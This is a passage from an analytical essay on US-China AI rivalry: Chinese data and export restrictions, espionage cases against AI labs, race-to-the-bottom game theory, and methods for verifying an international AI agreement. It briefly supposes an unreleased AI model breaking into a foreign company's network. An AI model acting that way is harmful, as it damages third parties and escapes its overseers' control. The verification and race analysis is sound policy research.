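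The *Journal* relied on unnamed sources, and CSET has confirmed only that CNKI told it in March 2023 about changes to its access. China also had older reasons for the restrictions. Its internet regulator had opened a security review of CNKI in June 2022 and began requiring reviews of major data exports that September. The think-tank reports may have affected which databases the regulator dealt with first, but they probably did not start the policy.

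Hannas and Chang expected a country to hide its science after a rival stole some of it. If the *Journal*'s sources are right, China hid some of its data because foreigners had read it lawfully and published what they found. This is a difficulty for the open-source view, because an analyst who publishes a finding also shows the rival which source to close, while an intelligence agency that reads the same records and publishes nothing can keep reading them.

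A CSET spokeswoman told The China Project that losing the data could lead to exaggerated views of China's technical advances, as people relied on hearsay instead. CSET had an interest in getting its access back, but the missile gap is one case where too little information did lead to exaggerated views of a rival.

### When research can count as espionage

China's revised anti-espionage law took effect on 1 July 2023. The previous definition of espionage covered state secrets and intelligence. *Safeguarding Our Future*, published by the US government's counterintelligence centre (NCSC), explains that the new definition extends to any documents, data, materials or items related to national security interests, and that the law does not define these terms. It warns of legal risks for journalists, academics, researchers and foreign companies.

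Victor Shih, who directs a China studies centre at the University of California San Diego, thought that even using public information could now break the law. He suggested that the government take sensitive data offline instead of leaving foreigners to guess.

The revision may have changed less than this implies. A&O Shearman's *The revised PRC Counter-Espionage Law* notes that Chinese courts could already punish people for passing on material not marked as secret, if they knew or should have known that it concerned national security. The authorities also acted before the revision took effect. In March 2023 they detained five Chinese employees of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies, and in April they questioned staff of the consultancy Bain in Shanghai.

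People in China who help an analyst in Washington may have much more to fear from Chinese police than she does. Vilma Seeberg, an American scholar of China, told Times Higher Education that if much of CNKI closed, researchers would have to go back to asking contacts in the country to take risks to send them data. A request that was ordinary scholarship before the closure could now look like an attempt to recruit an agent. A rise in Chinese espionage cases after 2023 would therefore be hard to interpret, since the law could produce one even if foreigners behaved as before.

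### Travel by AI researchers

In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. By May 2026 some of them needed official approval for any foreign trip, according to "China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms" in *The Straits Times*. China had long applied such rules to nuclear scientists and executives of state companies, and it now extended them to people at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Officials chose these people for their importance to the country as well as their rank.

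In September the government extended the travel-approval requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Separate rules that took effect on 15 September allow officials to stop people leaving the country over possible breaches of industrial and technological security. Both reports on the travel approvals rely on unnamed people, and outsiders do not know how many researchers need permission.

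The same people said that preventing technology leaks was a key aim. Beijing had recently had a public scare of this kind when Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved from China to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta for US$2 billion. In April 2026 the Chinese government ordered Meta to undo the purchase. A travel rule for researchers and their families would be a sensible response to the fear that foreign companies will hire the researchers. It would do much less to stop foreigners learning how advanced Chinese models are, because anyone can test the models that companies have released.

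The travel curbs still make China's progress harder to follow. Researchers talk about their plans at conferences, and a foreign intelligence officer can approach a researcher far more safely in Singapore than in Beijing. When researchers travel less, there are fewer chances to collect information, whether lawfully or secretly.

### Announcement 48

In June and July 2026, China's Commerce Ministry met with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. One person familiar with the talks told Reuters that officials had discussed making any theft or leak of AI technology an offence under China's national security law. Two sources said the authorities feared that Washington might use Anthropic's model Mythos, which is good at finding software flaws, against China. The Straits Times published the Reuters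 report as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

A formal proposal followed on 16 October. In Announcement 48, the Commerce Ministry, or 商务部 (2026), and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six AI technologies that China would ban from export and 17 that would need a licence. The main entries for anyone watching China's progress, mostly as Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists them, are these:

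| Technology | Proposed rule | When the rule would apply |
|---|---|---|
| Core technology of a large model, such as weights and source code | Licence | Training used at least 10²⁶ FLOP, or the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, or it ranks in the world's top ten for certain capabilities |
| Models that serve users after training on "important data" | Licence | With exceptions, for example if such data was a tiny share of the total |
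| Models that serve users after training on "core data" | Ban | Core data is a more sensitive class than important data |
| Design of AI chips | Licence | Chips at 14 nanometres or more advanced, or with advanced packaging |
| Software that links AI chips into large clusters | Licence | More than 10,000 chips, with further performance thresholds |
| AI that writes and disguises malicious code | Ban | It meets technical thresholds and could attack critical systems |

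A large model needs to meet only one of the three conditions in the first row. ChinaTalk (2026) found that no released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ FLOP, and that the largest had used about a fifth of that. But at the rate estimated earlier for the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, a run using every chip there would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 18 days, or 36 with 16-bit arithmetic. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, already had more than 2 trillion parameters. The top-ten condition could cover many more models, because the draft does not name a ranking and allows several kinds, including rankings by usage.

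### What the draft would leave open

Technology that a company has already released as open source, or that researchers have described in academic papers, would be exempt. Publishing the weights of a new model above the thresholds would still count as an export, but the ministry says it would grant the licence automatically. Foreigners could keep using a restricted model through an app or over the internet without a licence. Foreign testers would therefore lose much less access than the word "ban" suggests. Tests that need the weights, such as CAISI's test of GLM-5.2, are most at risk.

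It is unclear how automatic the licences would be. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, notes that China has issued automatic licences for imported goods since 2004, usually taking ten working days, but has no such procedure for technology. He thinks the government mainly wants to monitor exports. But it could later use the same licences to delay or block a release, and the rules are vague enough to cover more than models. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, a system that helps models answer users faster and more cheaply. Colville makes a case that it would need a licence, because it supports a DeepSeek model that topped a ranking of the most-used models.

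From the day of the announcement until the new list is final, companies must register with the ministry before they sell or license any of the 40 technologies abroad, or before a foreign buyer takes control of a company that owns one. The rule on foreign buyers would cover a deal like Meta's purchase of Manus. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the list that came with a registration requirement. The form also has a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant to cover open-source releases. If so, the Chinese government will learn about important models before foreigners do.

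The consultation closed on 15 November. Two days later, the state newspaper Global Times published *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), which called the revision routine and said companies could still export the vast majority of AI technology freely. No final list seems to have appeared by early December. *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, is dated 3 December and still describes a proposal, though its wording suggests that the firm wrote it during the consultation.

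The draft rules may even make China look more open for a while. They exempt published technology, which gives companies a reason to release their largest models before the rules are final. An analyst counting Chinese releases in late 2026 might conclude that the government was loosening its controls.

### Less publication by American laboratories

OpenAI left technical details out of its GPT-4 report, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, said soon afterwards that the company had been wrong to share as much as it once did. Two years later, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months so that competitors could not use them straight away. In 2017, Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models.

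American companies stopped publishing mainly because they compete with one another. Chinese analysts still lose access to the research, and because competition can explain a laboratory's silence, that silence is now weak evidence of a secret project. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of a safety problem, which also had nothing to do with spies.

Companies have tightened **security and staff vetting** specifically to guard against theft. In June 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that Google and OpenAI were screening staff more strictly because of fears of Chinese espionage. A year later it reported that OpenAI had limited the number of employees who knew about its most sensitive projects and had moved some of its technology onto computers without an internet connection. OpenAI had sped up these changes after DeepSeek released R1. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it was limiting how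 much data could leave the systems that hold its models' weights, so that a thief would need longer to copy them.

Fingerprint scanners at laboratory doors don't limit what outsiders can learn from research papers. But when fewer employees know about a project, fewer can describe it to a journalist or warn a regulator, and outsiders have learned a good deal about American laboratories from former employees. Stricter vetting may also push out Chinese-born researchers, who would then legally take what they know to China.

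The US government also closed a source in June 2026, when it ordered that foreign nationals have no access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, citing concern that foreign military intelligence might misuse them. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to The Straits Times. The government lifted the restriction on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards, but in July Mythos was still available only to some trusted American organisations. Chinese analysts had to rely on published scores for Mythos.

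### Thefts from American companies

The clearest court case is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In May 2022 he had begun copying confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. While still working for Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and he later founded his own AI company in China.

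Economic espionage requires intent to benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors pointed to Ding's application to a talent programme in Shanghai, in which he wrote that he would help China's computing infrastructure match international standards. The application shows that he hoped the Chinese state would support him, but not that it had sent him.

In one older case, the FBI arrested Xiaolang Zhang, an Apple engineer, in July 2018 as he was about to fly to China. He had planned to join a Chinese carmaker, and he later admitted stealing files on Apple's self-driving cars. American companies also accuse one another. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had taken its secrets when he accepted a job at OpenAI.

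One known break-in exposed information closer to what someone judging a rival's progress would want. In early 2023 an intruder read messages on an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their latest work. The company told its staff but not the public or the FBI, and the incident became known only when the *New York Times* reported it in July 2024. OpenAI believed the intruder was a private individual with no links to a foreign government. Counts of such cases miss any break-ins that victims keep secret.

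In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). A Chinese attempt to find out whether an American company was close to AGI would be a separate problem, and the company might never notice it.

Distillation is harder to classify because the company doing it uses a service its rival sells, though usually against the rival's terms. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for distillation. That September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory on the practice. China denied the accusation.

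Even if Anthropic's figure is right, the Chinese companies would have learned from those exchanges only about Claude models that customers could already use, not the ones Anthropic was still testing. Distillation is therefore a poor way to judge how far ahead a rival's secret work is.

### American spying on Chinese laboratories

Far less is known about American spying on China. The best-documented American operation against a Chinese technology company took place long before the present AI race. In 2014 the *New York Times* and *Der Spiegel*, using documents leaked by Edward Snowden, reported that the NSA had broken into Huawei's network, read its executives' email and copied the source code of some of its products. The agency wanted to learn about Huawei's ties to the Chinese army and to use the company's equipment to spy on its customers. American officials say they do not steal trade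 secrets to help American companies, but the NSA could do so if that policy changed, since it has already copied Huawei's source code.

In December 2024, China's national cybersecurity response centre in turn accused American intelligence of breaking into two technology organisations to steal commercial secrets. One designed advanced materials and the other worked on energy and digital technology. Neither was an AI laboratory. The centre published technical details of the alleged break-ins, but no proof that outsiders could easily check.

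Besides the recommendation in the 2025 AI Action Plan, there is at least one hint of more recent interest in AI. In June 2025 an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was doing more to support China's military and intelligence services than letting them use its published models. The official could have learned this from Chinese procurement records, intercepted messages or an agent, and the public cannot tell which.

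Nothing comparable to the Huawei documents seems to have become public about DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai. This is roughly what one would expect whether American agencies had no access to these companies or had excellent access that nobody had discovered. Beijing's talks about punishing AI theft show that officials worry about it, but they could have had foreign companies and departing employees in mind as much as the CIA.

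### Whether closure causes spying

These events have three possible explanations. Governments may spy to replace information they can no longer get from public sources, as Hannas and Chang predict. They may spy mainly to steal technology, regardless of how much their rivals publish. Or earlier thefts and export controls may have caused the closures.

A simple calculation shows when the first of these would matter. Suppose a government would gain T from stealing a rival's technology and W from knowing how far the rival has come. Public sources already supply a share s of that knowledge, and spying costs k, including the risk of exposure. Spying pays when:

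T + (1 − s)W > k

If T is 10, W is 4 and k is 8, spying is worthwhile even when public sources reveal everything (s = 1), so closing them doesn't change the government's decision. Now suppose T is only 2 and W is 10, with k still 8. When public sources supply 60% of what the government wants to know, spying is worth 6, which is less than k, so the government doesn't spy. If closures cut that share to 30%, spying is worth 9 and the government spies.

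China looks more like the first of these governments, because American companies have better models and more to steal. The United States looks more like the second. It leads in most areas, and Chinese laboratories have published many of their best methods, so it mostly lacks knowledge of their progress and plans. If closure causes spying, the effect should be easiest to find in American intelligence gathering on China, but there is almost no public evidence about that.

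Spying on technology companies began before the closures in both countries, which rules out the strongest version of the first explanation. Zhang's theft came in 2018, when American laboratories published freely, and Ding began copying files ten months before OpenAI's report on GPT-4. The NSA broke into Huawei when foreigners could still read all of CNKI. The closures may still have increased the spying.

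On the American side, the sequence of events fits Hannas and Chang's prediction. China restricted its databases in 2023, and in 2025 the AI Action Plan called for more intelligence on foreign AI. But DeepSeek's R1 shocked Washington in between, and that would have been reason enough for the plan's recommendation. The recommendation cites national security and does not mention lost access to databases.

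The stolen material also suggests that the thieves wanted the technology itself, rather than a replacement for public sources that had closed. Ding copied designs for building a data centre. A spy trying to replace closed sources would look for unpublished test results, research plans or the theses that CNKI no longer shows to foreigners. Only the intruder at OpenAI is known to have read anything like that, and he may have been acting alone.

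But court records overstate how much spying is theft. A thief has to use or sell what he takes, which gives the victim a chance to notice, while a spy who only reads may leave no trace. If there were 100 of each, and the authorities caught 10% of the thieves and 1% of the readers, the courts would see ten thieves and one reader. These rates are invented, but some bias of this kind is very likely.

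The third explanation has better support, at least for some of the closures. Google and OpenAI tightened their vetting because they feared espionage, and OpenAI sped up its other precautions after it accused DeepSeek of distillation. China has used its export list to respond to American pressure before. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), China added certain algorithms to the list in 2020 after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business.

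Beijing's stated motives for Announcement 48 are less clear. Xinhua, the state news agency, quotes the Commerce Ministry's spokesperson as saying that the controls are meant to prevent misuse of AI and keep it under human control. In a published question-and-answer, the ministry added that all major economies control exports in these fields to some degree, and that its measures were not aimed at any country. The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold matches one in a 2023 executive order by President Biden, so Chinese officials have at least studied American rules. They may have copied a convenient number without meaning to retaliate.

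The ministry says it is not targeting anyone, but it would say the same if it were retaliating, so its denial is weak evidence. The exemptions are better evidence, because a government that mainly wanted to hide its progress would be unlikely to promise automatic licences for publishing its best models. They fit better with a wish to profit from Chinese technology and to know where it is going.

None of the three explanations accounts for all the closures. OpenAI and Google DeepMind cut back their publications largely because of commercial competition, and China's limits on CNKI grew partly out of rules on data exports. The first explanation has not been tested in the case where it is most plausible. To test it, researchers would need to know what American agencies were asked to find out about Chinese AI before and after April 2023, and how much they spent on secret and open sources in each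 period. The House Intelligence Committee's proposed report on open-source spending would supply some of the spending data if Congress passes the bill and publishes the report, but the orders agencies give their spies will probably stay secret for decades.

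## Whether knowing more about a rival makes the race safer

Governments spy on a rival's AI projects, or ask the rival to disclose them, because they expect to be safer once they know how far it has come. In some mathematical models, however, this knowledge can make the race more dangerous. If two developers learn that they are nearly level, each has a reason to hurry, and hurrying usually means taking fewer precautions. Research on the causes of war suggests that knowing more can also reduce danger, because a government that cannot see what its rival is building may attack out of fear.

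### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score in the race is:

score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. Its safety level is the probability that the AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

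Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the stronger one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level s, the weaker team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. The weaker team would then win, with an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e) × s. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as:

(1 − e) × s ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ ÷ e

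The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses Δ ÷ e, or full safety if that exceeds 1. Armstrong and colleagues give this result. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. With an enmity of 0.5, its safety rises to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%. If a thief copied enough of the leader's work to cut the lead from 0.3 to 0.1, the risk with an enmity of 1 would rise from 70% to 90%.

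Armstrong and colleagues compare this case of public information with two others to see how knowledge affects the risk. Under private information, each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. Under no information, a team doesn't know even its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this last case was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI was to build.

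Suppose capabilities can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, enmity is 1, and the leading team has a capability of 0.9. Under private information, it chooses a safety level of 0.45, whatever its rival's capability. If both teams then learn that the rival's capability is only 0.3, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6. If they learn that the rival's capability is 0.8, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.1.

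The average effect depends on how often rivals turn out to be close. The table applies the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* to two teams. The range is the highest capability a team could have. When it is wide, skill matters more than cutting corners.

| Range of capability | Enmity | Risk with no information | Risk with private information | Risk with public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
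| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information increases the danger, which is true of moving from no information to either private or public information. But governments today already know a good deal about their own laboratories, so spying or disclosure would move them from private to public information. The table shows that this can reduce the risk as well as increase it.

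As the range widens, the risk of disaster falls faster under private information than under public information. Under private information only weak teams gamble, so a gambler wins only if both teams are weak, and the chance of that is inversely proportional to the square of the range. Under public information two strong teams will also gamble if they are close together, which has a chance inversely proportional to the range itself.

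Neither case describes successful spying, because the model assumes that both teams learn the same facts and that each knows the other has learned them. A successful spy informs only one side, without the other's knowledge.

### When luck helps to decide the winner

In *Racing to the Precipice* the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extend the model by giving the weaker team a chance. If one team's score is higher by d, its probability of winning is:

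p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × d))

Here exp is the exponential function and m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how reliably the better score wins. A team ahead by 0.3 wins 57% of the time when m is 1 and 95% of the time when m is 10. When m is low, cutting corners gains a team very little, so both teams are careful regardless of what they know about each other.

For a range of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is higher. As m grows without limit, their model turns into the older one. At these settings, the older formulas give a risk of just under 50% with either public or private information, so there are decisive races in which public information does not do much harm.

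They expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development and high once the remaining steps are clear. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 American scientists could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take, and the government greatly increased its spending.

AI's place on this scale is uncertain. Companies spend as if more computing power will reliably produce better models, which suggests a decisive race, at least to the next model. But developers often misjudge what a new model will be able to do, and prominent Chinese scientists doubt that language models can lead to AGI. In this model of the race, governments' beliefs matter more than the truth, because a state that wrongly thinks the remaining steps are clear will still cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned in 2023 that hype about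 rapid progress could add to the risk.

Their historical evidence is thin, with only one case for each combination of a small or large gap and public or private information. In the missile gap case, the United States wrongly believed it was far behind and built missiles in a hurry. Sputnik is their case of an open race between close rivals, since the United States launched its own satellite less than four months later. But Soviet engineers launched Sputnik on a version of the missile that had raised fears of a missile gap, so the two cases are hardly separate. South Africa, which secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990, is their example of a state that avoided a race by hiding its progress. But its rivals in that account include the two superpowers, which were not close to it in capability.

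In other models, a lead is less reassuring. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a larger gap makes a race safer when enmity is low but more dangerous when enmity is high. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which players deploy early for fear of coming second, however large the shared catastrophe might be. If this is right, convincing a rival that AGI is dangerous does little good.

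Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's tests, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. Both sides then take fewer precautions, because each is more exposed to the other's carelessness and benefits less from its own care. AI development probably resembles this version, since a developer that comes second is unlikely to switch off its machines.

### Ignorance as a reason to attack

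In all these models a state can only choose how carefully to race, but a real government can also attack. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models a state that could make a military investment large enough to shift the balance of power quickly. If its adversary can see the decision to invest, the threat of preventive war deters the state and there is peace. If the adversary cannot see it, the state may be tempted to build in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. The adversary knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence of a build-up.

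A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. A rival gives up 6 units to run a secret AGI project. It gains 8 if nobody interferes, but nothing if the watching government attacks. The watcher loses 20 if the project succeeds and loses 1 by attacking. An attack harms the rival equally whether or not it has a project.

If the watcher can see whether there is a project, it will attack any project that exists, so the rival never starts one and the watcher never attacks. If the watcher cannot see, this breaks down. A rival that expected no attack would start the project, and a watcher that expected a project would attack. The only stable outcome is for each side to act unpredictably:

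- The rival starts a project 5% of the time, because the watcher's expected loss from waiting (0.05 × 20) then equals the cost of attacking.
- The watcher attacks 25% of the time, because the rival's expected gain from a project (0.75 × 8) then equals what the project costs.

The watcher now attacks in a quarter of all cases, and 19 out of 20 of those attacks hit a rival with no project. Better information would prevent all of these mistaken attacks. The invasion of Iraq was similar in some ways, because the United States went to war over weapons programmes that had ended.

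This result depends on a credible threat. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so either would lose far more than 1 unit in 20 in an open war. If neither would attack, seeing a rival's project would not deter the rival. A state would lose less by carrying out covert sabotage, which is why the theory of mutual sabotage relies on it, but a rival might accept some sabotage and go ahead anyway.

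Accurate information can also make an attack more likely. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Bas and Coe in which a strong state watches a weaker one arm itself. In that model, the estimated time until the weaker state's programme is complete predicts preventive war better than the programme's existence does.

Some scholars think the danger of war from shifts in power is exaggerated. *Peaceful Uncertainty* points out that models of this kind usually assume states know future shifts in advance. When states have to estimate them from past and present capabilities, shifts in power still cause wars, but fewer than the older models predict, because a state that is unsure whether a rival will pull ahead has a reason to wait.

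States also create much of this uncertainty on purpose. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) model two states that start with no secrets and choose how much to arm before they bargain in a crisis. Each has an incentive to keep the other guessing about its exact strength, despite the risk of war this creates, because it may get a better bargain if its rival thinks it could be stronger than it is. If this applies to AI, neither Washington nor Beijing will disclose its position just because disclosure would make both safer.

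### Why the two kinds of model disagree

James Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* gives two main reasons why rational states might fight when both would be better off settling. They may have private information about their strength and resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to make a promise that the other side can trust. Fearon's account concerns states that can attack each other, whereas in the race models nobody can attack and the harm comes from an accident with the winner's technology.

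The two kinds of model also differ in what is unknown about the rival. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team knows that the other is racing and is uncertain only about its capability. In *Known Unknowns*, the adversary is uncertain whether the state has decided to build at all. So the models don't really contradict each other. Knowing that a rival is just behind gives a team a reason to skip tests, even though knowing that a rival has no secret project removes a reason to attack it.

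This suggests that states would gain most from disclosing whether they have secret projects and what precautions they take, and least from exchanging exact measurements of their best systems. These kinds of disclosure are hard to separate, because an inspector who confirms that a known laboratory has no secret project will probably see some of its results. American and Chinese officials also already know from tests that their countries' released models are months apart, so much of the harm from knowing a rival is close may already have happened. The main information still private is about the models inside the companies.

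Simulation games offer some evidence of how people behave when both dangers are present. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as the American and Chinese governments and AI companies. Players often used hacking for espionage. In "quite a few games", the side in second place learned of the leader's project from public research or spying, then attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. When all the research was public, the companies almost always ended up in a race.

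These findings come from the recollections of three people who ran the games, and they depend partly on the games' rules. Players had victory conditions to meet, and some of the most aggressive moves came on the final turns, when players would not face the consequences. Still, the games show that the same discovery can lead one group to negotiate and another to attack. Only a few groups agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly, and usually at least one party then cheated.

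### What an inspector learns besides compliance

An agreement to limit AI would need a way to detect cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control in general, because it has to make a state's arming transparent enough to show compliance but not so transparent that it threatens the state's security. According to the Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, which introduces a seminar by Vaynman, the information used for monitoring can also reveal other capabilities or military targets.

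Suppose inspectors need to see at least 60% of a laboratory's records to be confident of catching a violation, but its government would rather race than reveal more than 40%. No agreement is possible, even if both sides would prefer one to a race. An agreement becomes possible if a new method lets inspectors be as confident with 30% of the records, or if the government comes to fear the race enough to reveal 70%.

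The range of acceptable transparency may be particularly narrow for AI. An inspector who reads training code to check that it follows the rules can learn the ideas in it, whereas counting missiles does not teach an inspector how to build one. A list of declared data centres would also give targets to a state preparing sabotage.

China would also lose more from disclosure than the United States would. The location and size of many American data centres are already public, so the United States would lose little by declaring them. China would reveal more, including any smuggled American chips. A Chinese company that let American inspectors count its chips might give them evidence for an export-control case. The two governments could agree on an amnesty for chips already in China, but American officials would have to accept that China had benefited from the smuggling.

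In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make agreements between states more likely. States that used to rely on informal understandings may then hedge with a lightly monitored agreement, while states that expected deception may risk an agreement with intensive verification. Washington and Beijing expect each other to deceive over AI, so by this argument an agreement between them would probably need intrusive inspections, which also reveal the most.

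### Proposals for revealing less

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft of a US-China agreement. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². It would also prohibit keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility. At the 16-bit speed and 40% utilisation used earlier, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and about five years to reach the upper one.

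A cheat with 16 chips could still test new algorithms, so the draft also restricts research. Scher and colleagues would give inspectors physical access to the chips, and they expect the United States and China to keep gathering their own intelligence. They accept that verification might leak sensitive information and that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. The draft's limits are also very strict; DeepSeek's R1 took about four times the computing power they would allow.

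Inspectors could sometimes verify an agreement without seeing what the chips are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes limits on the data that can pass between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but only a slow one to the outside. The slow connection could carry a chatbot's text but not the far larger flow of data needed to train one model across many groups. An inspector could check the cables without reading any code, and would learn very little about the owner's methods.

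More ambitious methods would automate inspection. A secure processor attached to each AI chip could compare the contents of the chip's memory with what the owner has declared, and report only whether they match. Two governments could also test each other's unreleased models on hardware that runs only software both have approved. Both methods fail if one side can tamper with the hardware.

The table gives the estimates of readiness in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and in Scher's 2026 catalogue of 28 measures.

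| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Whether declared chips stay where they are | Possible at once, if inspectors have access |
| Interviews and whistleblower channels | Secret projects and false declarations | Straightforward, with precedents |
| Slow links between groups of chips | That the chips cannot efficiently join a large training run | Likely to need only minor changes to existing technology |
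| Secure processors attached to chips | Whether the work matches the declaration | One version could be designed and tested in under two years |
| Repeating part of a training run in a data centre both sides trust | Whether the owner described the run honestly | Difficult, because no such data centre exists |
| Testing a rival's secret model on secure hardware | What the model can do | Simple versions soon, but current chips may not withstand attacks by states |

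The verification methods that are ready rely mostly on people and physical access, while most of those designed to protect secrets still need research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that the vast majority of the approaches it covers need years of work. It also notes that greater access can often replace missing technology, but that access is what a suspicious government is least willing to give. In June 2026, Scher still said that most ways of verifying what chips are doing needed significant research.

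**Whistleblowers and interviews** are the best way of finding undeclared projects, and they need not expose much else. Scher suggests large rewards, modelled on those of an American financial regulator that pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than US$2 billion since 2010. He also suggests asylum for informants and their families. But a state would have to promise not to punish its own citizens for telling foreigners about a secret project. China's anti-espionage law could easily treat such a person as a spy, and American officials would probably see an OpenAI employee who informed Beijing in much the same way.

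Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Scher proposes that if inspectors interview an AI researcher, the researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. That would make it harder for an inspector to recruit the researcher as a spy, but few people would admit to a secret project with an official from their own government in the room.

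The same convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever demanded one. The possibility of an inspection may still deter cheating, but nobody knows whether a powerful state would open a sensitive site when asked. An AI agreement would depend on such inspections more than the chemical one has, because secret data centres are, in Scher's view, the hardest problem.

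Arms control treaties up to New START, signed in 2010, repeated the 1972 promise not to interfere with monitoring satellites. That promise would be easy to extend to satellite pictures of data centres. It could not sensibly cover hacking, because a laboratory that left its network open to foreign monitors would also leave it open to thieves. The promise would therefore protect methods that reveal computing power, but not those that might reveal what a company's best model can do.

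A country that is behind might also agree not to pursue one dangerous technology if the leader shares other discoveries in exchange, as in *The IAEA Solution*. When the rewards of leading are high, whether this works depends on how far ahead the leader is, so both sides need a fair idea of the gap before they can agree.

### The US-China dialogue and suspicion of inspections

After a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The American name does not necessarily mean the talks are about superintelligence,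 because a few days later Trump told federal agencies to use that term for AI in general.

Governments disclose something through an incident channel only when an incident happens, and only what they know and decide to report. If an unreleased American model broke into a Chinese company's network, Beijing would learn from an honest report that the model existed and something about its abilities. Both governments therefore have a reason to report late or leave things out. A lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, because a government with a dangerous secret project could keep silent as easily as one without.

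The channel could still be useful in a crisis. If an AI system attacked a foreign network by accident, an early message might keep the victim's government from treating the attack as deliberate. Regular talks might also reduce enmity, which in *Racing to the Precipice* lowers the risk even if neither side learns anything new about the other. Neither benefit would help a state judge how close its rival is to AGI.

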